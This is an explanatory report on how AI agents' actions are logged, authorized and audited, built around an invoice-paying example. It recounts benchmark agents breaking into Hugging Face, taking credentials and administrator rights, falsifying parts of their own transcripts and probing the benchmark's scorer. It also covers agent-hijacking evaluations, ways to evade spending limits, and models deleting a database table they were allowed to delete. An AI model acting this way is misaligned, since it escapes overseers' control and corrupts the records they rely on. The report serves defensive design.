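Processing time is unlikely to deter services from adopting receipts. On a laptop with a simulated log, Figuera measured about 0.45 milliseconds to create a receipt and 0.28 milliseconds to verify one. Services have little reason to adopt them, but Figuera suggests that regulation, payment systems that settle only with a receipt, or customers willing to pay for trust could change this.

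For the print-shop payment, an ordinary bank statement may be better than signed receipts. It lists every transfer from the account, whichever credential the agent used, though it may not identify the agent. Signed receipts would be more useful where no such statement exists, for example when an agent changes files at an outside service.

### Who can omit an entry, and who can invent one?

| Source | Who can omit an entry | Who can invent an entry | What it doesn't establish by itself |
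|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's log | The agent or its operator | The agent or its operator | Whether the transfer or the approval happened |
| Gateway's log | The gateway's operator, or an agent with another route to the bank | The gateway's operator, or a thief with its key | Whether the bank moved the money |
| Receiver's receipts | The receiver, the log when someone queries it, or an agent that uses another service or credential | The receiver, or a thief with its key | Whether the manager approved the transfer |

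Who controls the sources matters more than how many there are. If the company runs both the agent and the gateway, one administrator could remove the second transfer from both logs, but not from the bank's records. The bank has no record of the manager's approval, so the company still needs the gateway's log.

Several Internet-Drafts at the IETF, the body that develops internet standards, address parts of this problem. The IETF's SCITT working group covers transparency logs for supply chains. A SCITT receipt proves that a log contains a signed statement, but not that the statement is true.

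| Draft | Subject | Status |
|---|---|---|
| SCITT architecture | Publishing signed statements in transparency logs | Working-group draft, as of May 2026 |
| SCITT Reference APIs | Submitting statements to these logs and querying them | Working-group draft, as of May 2026 |
| Signed Decision Receipts (Farley) | A format for signed decisions to allow or deny access | Individual draft, as of May 2026 |
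| AgentROA (Michalak) | Signed receipts from a gateway, for SCITT-compatible logs | Individual draft, as of May 2026 |
| AI Identity Management System (AIMS) | Identity, authorization and audit records for agents | Working-group draft, first version, September 2026 |

An Internet-Draft is work in progress and may change or lapse. In the drafts by Farley and Michalak, the signer is normally a proxy or gateway that the agent's operator runs, so the receipts it signs belong with the gateway's log in the comparison above. Figuera found no SCITT working-group draft that applied the framework to agents' tool calls.

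AIMS requires audit records to be tamper-evident and, like Zhao, doesn't accept confirmation in a local interface alone as authorization. But Zhao points out that the minimum audit fields in AIMS include the requested action and not its arguments, such as the recipient. A record with only these fields could show that the agent requested a transfer, but not who was meant to receive the money.

### What the records of the Hugging Face intrusion showed

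In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on a cybersecurity benchmark broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Investigators had records from both sides.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, describes an analysis of the "full attacker action log", with more than 17,000 events. The company's later timeline, quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), covers only the actions that Hugging Face could recover, about 17,600. They came from "some of the agent logs" on an outside server the agents had used, and Hugging Face compared them with its own platform logs. "Full" therefore seems to describe the log the company had, not everything the agents did.

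Hugging Face could use these records to reconstruct the sequence of events and identify the customer content the agents accessed, which was limited to five datasets. It couldn't tell at first which model was behind the attack. It also had to infer the motive, which it concluded was to steal the benchmark's solutions. But Wijk and colleagues, who could read the agents' reasoning, concluded that they mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked. The receiver's records can be good evidence of what an agent did without showing why it did it.

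According to the page for SANS's security course *SEC536*, the events also included agents' monologues and benchmark code that looked like malicious software. A reader who took every logged line at face value could have reported attacks that never happened.

Wijk and colleagues, from the research organizations METR and Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI. They had about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files from a board the agents had used to communicate. To estimate how complete the transcripts were, they took 100 random messages from the board and searched the transcripts for the actions that had written them. They made this comparison only from messages to actions. The agents in the transcripts were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board, but many transcripts had gaps, so the investigators estimated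 that they had a bit over 90% of that activity.

The comparison could find gaps only in activity that had left a message on the board. The agents had also communicated in other places, though the investigators believe this was a small share of their communication.

Several questions remained open:

- **Timing:** the transcripts had no times for individual actions. The investigators estimated them and checked their method against 20 tool calls for which OpenAI retrieved exact times.
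- **Missing activity:** some transcripts had lost parts when the agents' environments were reset, and an unknown share ended early.
- **False entries:** in the roughly 7% of transcripts with falsified parts, the record showed one command where the agent had run another. The investigators found only obvious tests of this technique but couldn't rule out subtler uses.
- **Deleted messages:** OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, after agents had gained administrator rights over the system that held it. The investigators thought it unlikely that agents had altered the messages but couldn't exclude it.

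The investigators also depended on OpenAI for their data. They could request more but couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves, and OpenAI attested that the transcripts were unredacted. Most of the analysis came from AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had also taken part in the attack. The investigators found errors in this analysis and expected that others remained. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says the company brought in outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to validate key findings.

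The agents obtained credentials and got into several of Hugging Face's internal clusters, so a service attacked in this way can't assume that its own logs are safe. If the print shop's payment depended on a receiver's records, that receiver should keep a copy on a system that credentials obtained in such an attack can't open.

### Do record-keeping rules require completeness?

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)" over their lifetime. Under a July 2026 amendment, this duty applies from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I. Figuera notes that Article 26 also requires organizations that use high-risk systems to keep logs for six months.

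Zhao argues that Article 12 requires logging but doesn't specify which records would settle a claim about an agent or who should write them. A company could therefore keep a working log for the required time and still be unable to show that it contains every transfer. An agent that only pays invoices may not count as high-risk in the first place.

Technical standards may add detail. In September 2026, an international standard on AI logging, ISO/IEC 24970, was at the final-draft stage, and a European one, prEN 18229-1, was awaiting approval.

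Zhao proposes that guidance ask organizations to name a second writer for every class of consequential action and routinely compare the two records. For payments, the company could do this now by having someone who doesn't run the agent get the statement directly from the bank and check it against the log. A monthly check would probably find the second $500 transfer, but perhaps too late to get the money back.

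## What has been proved about the mechanisms taken together?

*Proof of Execution*, a manuscript by Rhodes and Kang dated April 2026, is the fullest attempt to prove that the mechanisms described so far leave no gaps when a company installs all of them. Its main theorem is that if an execution passes a fixed set of checks and something forbidden still happens, then someone forged a signature, two different inputs had the same hash, or the company's installation broke a condition that the proof assumes.

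### A contract, a record and the saved inputs

Rhodes and Kang describe an execution as a triple (C, T, R). C is the contract, which specifies what the run may do, such as paying invoice 1042 after the finance manager approves it. T is the event record, in which each event points to the events that led to it. R is the context for re-execution, which includes random seeds and saved inputs such as the invoice text and the bank's reply.

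The validator reads all three and computes

```
PoE(C, T, R) = 1  ⇔  WF(C, T, R) ∧ I1 ∧ I2 ∧ I3 ∧ I4 ∧ I5a
```

WF means that the record is well formed. For instance, its events can't form a loop, and concurrent changes to the same resource have a definite order. Each of the other five checks belongs to one guarantee:

| Check on the record | Guarantee about what happened |
|---|---|
| I1: a valid gateway decision allows the run | G1: no effect occurred without a valid permission |
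| I2: each effect cites exactly one gateway decision that allowed it | G2: each effect stayed within the scope of a gateway decision |
| I3: after a denial, no later event on that branch has an effect | G3: denied actions changed nothing durable |
| I4: unbroken hashes and seals link the events | G4: the record is an unaltered account of what occurred |
| I5a: the inputs that events declare match those saved in R | G5: re-execution gives the same result and the same lasting changes |

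The checks concern a file, so a program can evaluate them. The theorem has to connect these checks to the guarantees, which concern events at the bank and on the company's machines that the validator can't observe.

If every check passes, the system can issue a certificate of validity signed with the gateway's key. A business partner who receives this certificate must trust what the gateway reports about its own work, unless the partner also has C, T and R and can run the validator.

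### Seven assumptions and one inequality

The cryptographic assumptions, A1 and A2, are that nobody can feasibly forge a signature or find two inputs with the same hash. A3 to A7 concern the deployment and include a single source of gateway decisions (A3), an entry in the record for every effect (A5), a complete declaration of everything the run depends on (A6) and clocks that never run backwards. Rhodes and Kang derive A5 from their lemma on credentials that only the executor holds.

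The company can satisfy the first two by choosing standard algorithms that many experts have tried to break. It has to verify the others itself, and they can stop being true whenever someone logs in to the bank from the wrong machine.

The theorem takes the form of a game. An attacker A with limited computing time can request gateway decisions and recorder seals, register contracts and trigger revocations. A wins by producing an execution that the validator accepts although a guarantee failed. The probability of winning, Adv(A), has an upper limit:

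```
Adv(A) ≤ q_gw  · Adv_sig(B_gw)
       + q_rec · Adv_sig(B_rec)
       + q_H²  · Adv_coll(B_H)
       + ε_tc + ε_dep + ε_clock
```

In the first three terms, q_gw, q_rec and q_H are the maximum numbers of gateway decisions, recorder seals and hashes. Each B is a procedure that turns a successful attack into a break of the underlying cryptography. For example, B_gw searches the winning record for a gateway decision that the gateway never signed, and returns it as a forged signature. The three ε terms are the probabilities that deployment assumptions fail.

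Rhodes and Kang don't estimate any of these values. The numbers below are made up to show how the terms compare:

| Term | Failure | Illustrative value |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway signatures | Someone forges a gateway decision | 10^9 × 10^−30 = 10^−21 |
| Recorder signatures | Someone forges a seal | 10^9 × 10^−30 = 10^−21 |
| Hashes | Two different inputs have the same hash | (10^12)² × 10^−38 = 10^−14 |
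| ε_tc | An effect has no entry in the record | 0.001 |
| ε_dep | The run depends on something undeclared | 0.01 |
| ε_clock | A clock runs backwards | 0.00001 |

The total is about 1.1%, and the deployment terms are roughly a trillion times larger than the cryptographic ones. Perfect cryptography would therefore leave the total virtually unchanged, while halving the chance of an undeclared dependency would lower it to 0.6%.

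The multipliers q_gw and q_H² look unnecessary, because the procedures find the forgery or collision by searching the record rather than guessing where it is. They only loosen the bound, which hardly matters at these magnitudes. A more important gap is that the bound has three deployment terms for five deployment assumptions. It has no term for A3, so it doesn't apply to a company with two gateways that decide independently. Rhodes and Kang leave groups of gateways that vote on a decision to future work.

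### What does a failure probability mean against an attacker?

Suppose one company in a thousand has a forgotten login like the treasurer's open browser session. Then ε_tc = 0.001 is a reasonable figure for a company picked at random, but attackers don't pick companies at random. For a company that has the login, an attacker who finds it can succeed almost every time, so ε_tc should be close to 1 and the bound rules out almost nothing.

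The theorem covers every attacker within the limit on computing time, including those who search for gaps. ε_tc therefore has to be the failure probability against the best of them, and an accident rate measured in normal operation could be far too low. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from the US standards agency NIST, reports that the strongest existing attack on an agent worked in 11% of cases, while the strongest attack developed for the agent's model worked in 81%. The model dates from October 2024 and the tests concern the planner, but the chance of failure through a leaked credential or an undeclared dependency probably depends on the attacker's effort in a similar way.

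It seems more sensible to use the ε terms as a list of things to inspect than to add them up.

### Does every violation lead to a listed failure?

Rhodes and Kang call the last step of the proof essentially a union bound, the rule that the probability of at least one of several events is at most the sum of their probabilities. That step is sound, but the paper only sketches the difficult part before it, which has to show that every broken guarantee leads to one of the six failures in the table.

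The sketch is convincing for a transfer after a denial. If the record contains the transfer, I3 fails and the validator rejects the record. To win, the attacker must either keep the transfer out of the record, which ε_tc covers, or alter the record, which requires forging a seal or finding a hash collision.

A double payment is harder to place. I2, as printed, lets two transfers cite the same gateway decision, and the other checks can pass too if the record is honest and complete. Whether the theorem survives depends on what the guarantees mean:

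- If G1 and G2 only require each transfer to have a valid permission and stay within its scope, both hold. The theorem is then correct, but the company has still paid $1,000.
- If the scope of a decision includes "once", G2 fails. Nobody has forged anything, no hashes collide, and the deployment assumptions can all hold, so this is a counterexample to the theorem.

Rhodes and Kang could fix this by limiting how many effects may cite one decision. The validator could easily count the citations, but it would detect the second payment only after it was made. To prevent that payment, the company needs something like the budgets of Xu and colleagues, or the method in *LEANGUARD* (2026), which records a reservation before the tool runs. The reservation blocks a repeat of a single-use operation while its outcome is unknown.

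A false entry also fits the list badly. If a faulty executor pays the attacker but reports "print shop" to the recorder, the recorder seals a false entry. G4 then fails without a forgery or a collision, because the record doesn't match what occurred. Only ε_tc could cover this case, but the transfer does have an entry. The theorem holds here only if A5 also requires entries to be true. The lemma on executor-only credentials doesn't provide that, because it ensures only that the executor reports something before each commit.

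### Are all five checks necessary?

A second theorem states that none of the five checks is redundant. For each of I1 to I4, Rhodes and Kang describe a system that is supposed to satisfy all seven assumptions and the other four checks but violate the matching guarantee. Each construction is about a line long, and three of them are doubtful.

In the example for I2, the executor writes through a side channel and cites a decision that isn't the gateway's official one. The paper doesn't specify whether a second gateway issued that decision, which would make A3 false, or someone invented the reference, in which case A3 can hold.

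The example for I3 is the cache entry written after a denial. The other checks, including I2, have to pass, so the entry must cite a decision that allowed it, but the example doesn't mention one.

In the example for I4, the recorder replaces an old event and generates a new seal for it, which conflicts with the paper's requirement that the recorder only append. If the recorder reseals only that event, the link from the next event breaks and I4 fails, as the example requires. If it reseals all later events too, I4 passes even though the history is false. No outsider forged a signature, so the soundness theorem can cover this case only by assuming an honest recorder.

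The example for the fifth check has a different problem, which Rhodes and Kang partly acknowledge. It shows that the check is insufficient, but not that it is necessary. A system reads a hidden input z, I5a passes because it checks only declared inputs, and re-execution gives a different result. This system violates A6, as the paper states. To show that I5a is necessary, an example would have to fail I5a and nothing else. For instance, an event might declare that the bank replied "accepted" while the saved context contains "rejected", so that re-execution takes the wrong branch.

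The theorem can probably be repaired, and the soundness theorem doesn't rely on it. A redundant check would cost the company very little.

### What machine-checked proofs add

Proof assistants such as Lean check every step of a formal proof, so a gap like the one for double payments is harder to overlook. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) uses Lean for the narrower question of whether an action still has complete, current authority when it takes effect.

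The paper shows how separate checks can together allow an action that nobody approved. In the print shop example, the manager approves the transfer while the supplier directory is at version 7. The shop's account number then changes, which creates version 8. She approves the transfer again under version 8, then withdraws that approval, but the first one is still live. A system that checks separately for a live approval and the current directory version finds both, although no live approval covers the new account.

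Santos-Grueiro avoids this by requiring the approval, the directory version and the other facts to belong to the same justification. A proof checked in Lean shows that the selection procedure does this, and that a single-use grant authorizes only the exact action for which the approval service issued it. The proof assumes that the services issuing these facts are honest, and it does not cover facts that the policy omits or effects that bypass the checked service. These conditions resemble A5 and A6, so the proof does not help a company with a forgotten login.

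The formal model may also differ from the software. *Agenra* uses Lean as well, and its audit rejects unfinished proofs and added axioms. But only some of its proofs cover the checking functions that the software runs. Others cover companion models, and none cover tool declarations or hidden effects.

### Re-execution and its three kinds of input

The third theorem concerns re-execution. If an execution passes the validator, if A6 holds, and if the software that interprets the run is deterministic, then G5 holds and a second run with the saved context matches the first.

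The proof goes through the events one at a time. Both runs start from the same contract and context. At each event, I5a ensures that the declared inputs match the saved ones, and A6 ensures that there are no other inputs. Deterministic software with the same state and the same inputs reaches the same next state, so the two runs still match after the last event.

How much this is worth depends on the inputs, which Rhodes and Kang divide into three kinds:

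| Kind of input | Example from the payment | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Deterministic | Converting "$500" to "500.00 USD" | Compute it again |
| Can be captured | The invoice file, the bank's reply | Read the saved copy |
| Nondeterministic and not captured | A hosted model's answer that nobody saved | Outside the guarantee |

A hosted model is the hard case because it can give different answers to the same prompt even at temperature 0, the setting at which it should always choose the most likely next token (a word or part of a word). In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a post by the AI company Thinking Machines, 1,000 runs of one large open model on the same prompt at temperature 0 produced 80 different texts. All 1,000 runs matched for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Richard Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

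Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of the additions affects the result. A server processes several users' requests together, and the size of the group can change that order, so the answer can depend on how busy the server is. With software that keeps the order fixed, all 1,000 texts were identical. In a speed test with a smaller model, the improved version of this software took 42 seconds for a job that normally took 26.

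Faults at the provider can have larger effects. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) reports that, in the worst hour, a routing error sent up to 16% of requests for one model to the wrong kind of server. If the agent had proposed its payment in that hour, an auditor rerunning the prompt a month later would have used repaired servers.

One solution is to save the model's answer and treat it as an input. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) describes a tool that does this to find the step that caused an agent's failure. The tool records the model's output, re-executes the surrounding software, and measures how often a repeated model call leads to the same action. A local model with a fixed seed, running a single stream of requests, repeated its actions exactly.

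Saving the model's answer moves the model from the third row of the table to the second, but it narrows what re-execution tests. If someone replaces the answer with "pay the attacker" before the recorder seals it, re-execution reproduces the payment. Matching runs then show only that the company's software would respond to this answer the same way again.

Checking the answer itself requires the provider's cooperation or access to the model. In *DiFR* (2025), a verifier repeats the computation with the provider's random seed, and over 98% of the tokens match exactly. Where a token differs, there are usually only two or three plausible alternatives, so a changed digit in an account number might still stand out. In *IMMACULATE* (2026), the provider publishes a hash that commits it to one model. An auditor sends queries as an ordinary user, then reveals its identity and demands proof that the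 provider processed them correctly. This tests whether the provider is generally honest, but doesn't verify the answer behind a particular payment.

The company may not need identical wording from every run. *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes* (2026) distinguishes variation in a model's output from variation that changes the process. For the payment, an auditor could compare the canonical actions from repeated runs. Eighty different phrasings are harmless if they all lead to the same $500 transfer, but even one run that names a different account needs an explanation.

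### The prototype

Rhodes and Kang tested a prototype on one desktop-class machine, with 1,000 trials per workload. The comparison was with calling the tools directly:

| Workload | Direct call | With all checks | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| One action | 4.1 ms | 6.8 ms | 65.9% |
| Pipeline of five steps | 18.4 ms | 20.9 ms | 13.6% |
| Batch of 50 in parallel | 61.2 ms | 63.9 ms | 4.4% |

The increase is about 2.7 milliseconds for both the single action and the batch, so the percentage is lower for the batch mainly because the batch takes longer to run. For a bank transfer, either figure is negligible.

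The pipeline's measured increase of 2.5 milliseconds is oddly small, though. A gateway decision takes 1.1 milliseconds and a seal takes 0.8, so five consecutive steps that each need both should add at least 9.5 milliseconds. Perhaps only one of the five steps had an effect, or the prototype made a single decision for the whole pipeline. If it made a single decision, the figures underestimate how long it takes to check every action.

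Event records take little storage. Rhodes and Kang estimate 330 megabytes for 30 days at 10,000 executions a day. Re-execution also requires saved inputs, which may add ten to a hundred times as much, or about 3 to 33 gigabytes, for an agent that reads long documents.

In attack tests that Rhodes and Kang present only as confirmation of the mechanism, the validator rejected every attack and accepted every unmodified record. The rejections follow from the construction, because the validator checks for a valid gateway decision and the injected writes lacked one. Repeating the test 10,000 times provides good evidence that the code has no intermittent fault, but little further evidence about attackers. The injected writes also appeared in the record, where the validator could check them. A transfer through the treasurer's browser session would not appear there, so the validator could not reject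 it.

### What an independent test would have to add

The first addition is testing across several machines. On one computer, every component reads the same clock and messages rarely get lost. When the gateway, executor and recorder run on separate machines, their clocks can disagree and a seal can arrive after the executor has timed out. A test could cut connections and shift clocks while payments are in progress. Rhodes and Kang plan measurements on several machines for their companion paper, along with a test of re-execution after 30 days.

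The attackers should be outsiders who profit from finding a gap. NIST's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a contest in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents and found at least one successful attack against each of the 13 models. A similar contest for the execution layer could pay for any transfer that violates a guarantee without being rejected, including transfers that are never recorded. Participants would need freedom to look for stray credentials and undeclared inputs, because the proof already covers forged signatures.

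Real workloads would reveal problems that an injected write can't. Santos-Grueiro came closer to testing on real workloads by adding checks to LangChain, a widely used agent framework, without modifying it. The checks blocked 28 writes that had lost their authorization but that the normal approval process still carried out. These tests also ran on cloud machines, but the system's developer ran them.

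The print-shop company could run a month-long trial on ordinary invoices. Re-executing every payment in a closed test environment would show how often an undeclared input changes the result. Comparing the record with the bank statement would show how often a transfer has no entry. These would be the first real figures for ε_dep and ε_tc, though only for accidental failures. The trial should also count the legitimate payments that the system blocks, a number the prototype's tests didn't measure.

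## Which threats remain outside the models?

A company could run every mechanism described so far correctly and still lose money. The designers mostly acknowledge this in their lists of exclusions, which are easy to skip.

### A fraudulent invoice below the limit

Suppose the company now lets the agent pay invoices of up to $600 without approval. An attacker sends a $480 invoice for toner that nobody ordered. The planner proposes the payment, the gateway finds it within the limit, the executor pays, and the recorder seals an accurate record. The result is the same whether hidden text corrupted the planner or the planner mistook the invoice for a genuine one.

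Rhodes and Kang leave compromise of the planner outside their model and claim only to limit its effects to what the contract allows. Xu and colleagues rely on another component to decide whether the first payment is legitimate, and *Faramesh* excludes the question of whether an agent's intent is correct.

Confinement helps more when the contract is narrower. In an example by Rhodes and Kang, an agent looks up two weeks of prices for a share under a contract that resolves to 13 capabilities. The task uses only two of them, but a corrupted planner could also try to use the other 11.

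Even with a daily cap of $1,000, a corrupted planner could take $22,000 in 22 working days if the company checks its bank statement only once a month.

The company has to weigh fraud against useful work when it chooses a limit. *Insuring Every Action* (Chen, 2026) borrows a method from insurance. Before a risky action runs, the system sets aside a reserve to cover the loss the action might cause, and the action runs only if the reserve fits into the remaining budget. Chen tested this on a simulated customer-service desk with five scenarios. Wrongly refusing a customer also counted as a loss, because otherwise a system that blocked everything would have looked best.

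| Budget | Share of the agent's authority released | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20% | $13 |
| 400 | 63% | $52 |
| 700 | 77% | $147 |
| 1,000 | 100% | $302 |

Raising the budget from 400 to 700 released only a little more authority but nearly tripled the loss. The dollar amounts come from an invented loss model, so they are weak evidence of what real companies would lose. But the print-shop company could plot the same kind of curve from its own past invoices.

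### A contract that permits harm

At the end of a busy month, the finance manager might sign a contract that lets the agent pay "all open invoices", including the fraudulent one for toner. Rhodes and Kang's checks would all pass, and the company would receive a certificate of validity for that payment. Rhodes and Kang acknowledge that the certificate doesn't show whether the contract was well chosen, and they leave writing, reviewing and revoking contracts to others.

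The certificate could even make further fraud easier, because in this design a valid certificate can authorize the next step of a workflow. That step might, for example, add every paid supplier to the list of known payees, including a fraudulent one.

Revoking the contract affects only later payments. If the company revokes it at noon, a payment from 11 a.m. remains valid. The company can separately revoke the certificate for that payment so that later steps no longer rely on it, but this doesn't return the money.

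Errico proposes a category of forbidden actions, such as deleting a production database, that the system denies whatever the user asked for. For payments, this could be a ban on transfers above $10,000. Such bans stop disasters that somebody anticipated, but this one would not stop the payment of a $480 toner invoice.

When a permission is too broad, the outcome depends on the model. Chen asked three language models to retire a database table that looked unused but was still needed. With a budget large enough to cover the deletion, two models deleted the table in all five of their runs, and the third did so in two of five. With a budget of 500, none of the 15 runs deleted the table, but the setup guaranteed this because the deletion needed a reserve of about 6,359. This was a pilot test without an attacker, so it doesn't show which model is safer in general.

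### Allowed steps that add up to harm

The simplest way around a limit is to split the amount. In one of Chen's tests, a $500 refund required a reserve of 675, so a system with a budget of 500 blocked it. Ten $50 coupons required no reserve because each was small enough to pass on its own, so the system issued the full $500.

Chen's remedy adds up the amounts that one customer receives from one merchant within a time window. If E is the total, the required reserve is

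```
reserve(E) = 1.5 × max(E − 50, 0)
```

For ten coupons this gives 1.5 × 450 = 675, the same as for the single refund. But if the system calculates the reserve one coupon at a time, the first adds nothing and each later one adds 75. Seven coupons, worth $350, then fit into the budget of 500. Chen therefore also requires the system to calculate the reserve for the whole bundle before it releases any of it.

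This worked in Chen's test, where the system knew about all ten coupons in advance. A planner that proposes them one at a time might still get $350, and a customer could start a new total by using a second account.

Totals don't help when the harm isn't an amount of money. For example, an agent that is allowed to read the customer table and email partners can leak customer data by doing both. The print-shop company's agent could likewise leak the supplier directory, which contains account numbers, by attaching it to a payment confirmation for the print shop.

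Errico's specification, AARM, therefore requires the system to accumulate context during a session:

```
C_n = C_(n-1) ∪ {a_n, o_n, δ_n}
```

C_n is the context after step n, a_n is the action and o_n is its output. The last part, δ_n, contains signals that the system derives, such as how sensitive the data is and whether the agent has gone beyond the expected scope. The gateway evaluates each new action together with this context. A rule for the directory could look like this:

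```
match:    action.tool == "email"
          AND recipient is outside the company
          AND context contains CONFIDENTIAL
decision: DENY
```

The rule doesn't need to judge anyone's intent, but it depends on someone labeling the directory as confidential. If the system can't classify some data, AARM requires it to assume the highest sensitivity level. In a company that labels few files, the agent might therefore be unable to email any supplier after opening its first file.

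The label applies to the whole session, so it still works if the model rewords the account numbers, but the rule also blocks a harmless confirmation without an attachment. Tracking the data itself through a model's rewording is an open problem, according to Errico. An agent that saves the account numbers in its memory on Monday and sends them in a new session on Tuesday may get past the rule, because the new session starts with a new context.

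AARM can also use context to relax a rule. If a user asks the agent to "clean up my test data", the system may allow a deletion it would normally deny, or ask a person to approve it. Relaxing rules is riskier than tightening them, because the context also contains tool outputs, which an attacker may have written. For payments, it seems safer to ask a person for approval.

### Can the gateway judge intent?

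AARM also has an optional measure of how far an action has moved from the user's request. An embedding model turns the original request r0 and the action a_n into vectors, and the system compares their directions:

```
d(r0, a_n) = 1 − cosine(embed(r0), embed(a_n))
```

The distance is 0 if the vectors point in the same direction and 1 if they are at right angles. In one of Errico's examples, a user asks for a summary of quarterly sales for the company's leadership, but the agent tries to email customer data to an outside partner. This action has a distance of 0.72.

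To detect gradual drift, the system should also combine the distances over several steps. Errico suggests keeping the highest value so far or a moving average, among other methods. For the agent that prepares for a client meeting and ends up opening confidential strategy documents, six steps might have distances of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6. If the system intervenes above 0.45, the highest value triggers it at the fifth step. A moving average that gives half the weight to the newest step triggers it only at the sixth, when the agent tries to open the documents. But if a single unusual step at 0.6 follows several at 0.1, the average rises only to 0.35, whereas the highest value triggers a false alarm.

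Errico reports no tests of the measure and sets no threshold, so it's unclear how many legitimate actions it would stop. Like the vectors in *SentinelAgent*, it is probably better at detecting a change of topic than at detecting fraud, so it could easily miss the toner invoice.

*Faramesh* deliberately leaves out intent, arguing that judging it would violate three guarantees: identical inputs give identical decisions, an auditor can recompute those decisions, and nothing can bypass the gateway. This is a strong argument against using a language model to judge intent. An attacker might persuade the model, and the company might be unable to explain why the model allowed one payment and blocked a similar one.

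The argument is weaker against session context. Decisions in *Faramesh* already depend on the system's state, which could include the session's history. The rule about confidential data would then be as deterministic as a spending limit. Even a rule that uses the distance could be deterministic if the gateway computed the distance once, recorded it and applied a fixed threshold. An auditor could then recompute the decision from the recorded distance, though recomputing the distance itself might give a slightly different result on other hardware.

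A more basic problem is that the distance doesn't reliably indicate what the clerk wanted. It can change when the clerk rewords the request, so two clerks who want the same thing may get different decisions.

*Faramesh* claims that its guarantees are sufficient to govern real-world effects. This seems too strong for the emailed supplier directory, where the harm comes from the combination of steps. Errico has a better answer to that case, but leaves open whether anyone can build a reliable classifier of intent or whether some attacks will always look like legitimate work. A company could use rules about the session's history to deny actions outright, and use the distance only to decide when to ask a person. It would still have to limit how often it asks, to avoid overwhelming the approver.

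### Wrong information in the trusted part

Suppose an administrator mistakenly registers the bank's transfer tool as read-only. If the gateway doesn't require approval for read-only tools, the agent can move money without approval. The gateway works as designed, but the information it relies on is wrong.

Xu and colleagues tested how much damage such errors can do. They ran 9,584 security cases with correct information, then introduced one kind of error at a time:

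| Information given to the system | Unsafe cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0 | 0% |
| Tools with side effects labeled as read-only | 9,302 | 97.1% |
| Outside text treated as having the user's authority | 9,020 | 94.1% |
| Organization's policy left out | 141 | 1.5% |

In the second error, for example, the system would treat a sentence in the invoice as if the clerk had written it. The figure in the last row is probably low because the system could reject most of the chosen test cases without the organization's policy. At the print-shop company, that policy includes the rule that the finance manager approves every payment, so leaving out the policy would remove the main protection.

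Signing the tool descriptions prevents tampering but doesn't correct mistakes. In another test, Xu and colleagues took 74 tool descriptions, 27 of them for high-risk tools, and lowered the risk labels. A system that accepted unsigned labels let all 27 high-risk tools through, while one that used signed descriptions blocked them all. But if the administrator signs a description with the wrong label, the signature is still valid and the gateway applies that label.

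Chen found a similar problem with a tool that sends raw commands to a database. The system classified a command to delete a table as an ordinary outside commitment and set aside 230 instead of 1,000, so the deletion fit into a budget of 500. In Chen's fix, a program works out what the command does before the system sets aside any budget. Classifying actions by their effect also caught a permanent deletion disguised as archiving an account. However, the program recognizes only the command patterns in the test, so an attacker might get past it by writing the command another way.

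The company could check its labels by running each tool on a copy of its data and comparing the data before and after. This could still miss a tool that changes data only when called with certain arguments. It therefore seems safest to assume that a tool can change data until someone has examined it.

A system can record where each sentence came from, but it's harder to decide how much authority the sentence has. If a clerk writes "do what the print shop's email says", the email is still outside text, but the clerk has given it some authority. If the email includes a new account number, the record of sources doesn't show whether the clerk meant to accept that too.

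### Compromise of the gateway or the recorder

An intruder who steals the gateway's signing key can sign a permit for a $5,000 transfer to their own account, and the executor will accept it. Rhodes and Kang assume that the gateway's and recorder's keys are safe. Errico trusts the whole AARM system and the hardware, operating system and network it runs on, and acknowledges that compromising AARM would undermine every guarantee. Chen's threat model excludes stolen credentials and a compromised executor.

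Errico mentions groups of gateways that decide together, as do Rhodes and Kang, but only as a subject for future work. In such a system, the executor would accept a permit only if enough gateways had signed it. Standard designs use four gateways and require three signatures to tolerate one dishonest gateway. Any two groups of three then share an honest member, which would refuse to sign two conflicting decisions, such as two different uses of a single-use approval.

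Rhodes and Kang list what their model would need for this:

- a version of their gateway check that works for group decisions
- certificates showing that enough gateways agreed
- a procedure for cases where the gateway leading the vote fails or a gateway sends conflicting messages
- a proof that the whole arrangement is safe

Voting protects against one stolen key or one compromised machine, but not against errors that all the gateways share. If the four gateways use the same altered supplier directory, they will all approve a transfer to the attacker's account. An administrator with access to all four machines could also control the vote.

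Voting is another reason to require determinism, as *Faramesh* does, because honest gateways must reach the same decision from the same inputs. If they computed an action's distance from the request slightly differently, a value near the threshold could split the vote and block a legitimate payment.

Errico also suggests special hardware. A hardware security module stores a signing key and signs messages without revealing the key. A trusted execution environment is a protected area of a processor that shields a running program from the rest of the machine. It can also sign a statement identifying the program it loaded. Together, they would make it much harder for the company's administrator to copy the gateway's key or secretly replace its software.

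An intruder who can send requests to the module may not need to copy the key, because the module will sign a false permit if the request looks valid. Rhodes and Kang also point out that an attested program can still take unauthorized actions. Attestation shows that the right program is running, but the program may contain a bug or work from an old backup that lacks the latest payments. They exclude physical side channels, which could include measuring a chip's power use to learn its key. None of these papers tests voting or attested hardware.

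Neither measure stops a compromised executor, which holds the bank credential and can pay without going through any gateway. For large transfers, the company could ask its bank to require a separate release by the finance manager, so that the executor's credential alone would not be enough.

### Effects outside the declared boundary

Rhodes and Kang's guarantees apply only within a boundary the company declares. If the company includes its bank account, an unrecorded transfer from that account counts as a failure. But if nobody lists the company credit card saved in an online shop, the agent can order goods with it without violating any guarantee. A company can therefore make its guarantees easier to meet by declaring a smaller boundary. A business partner who receives a certificate should ask what it covers.

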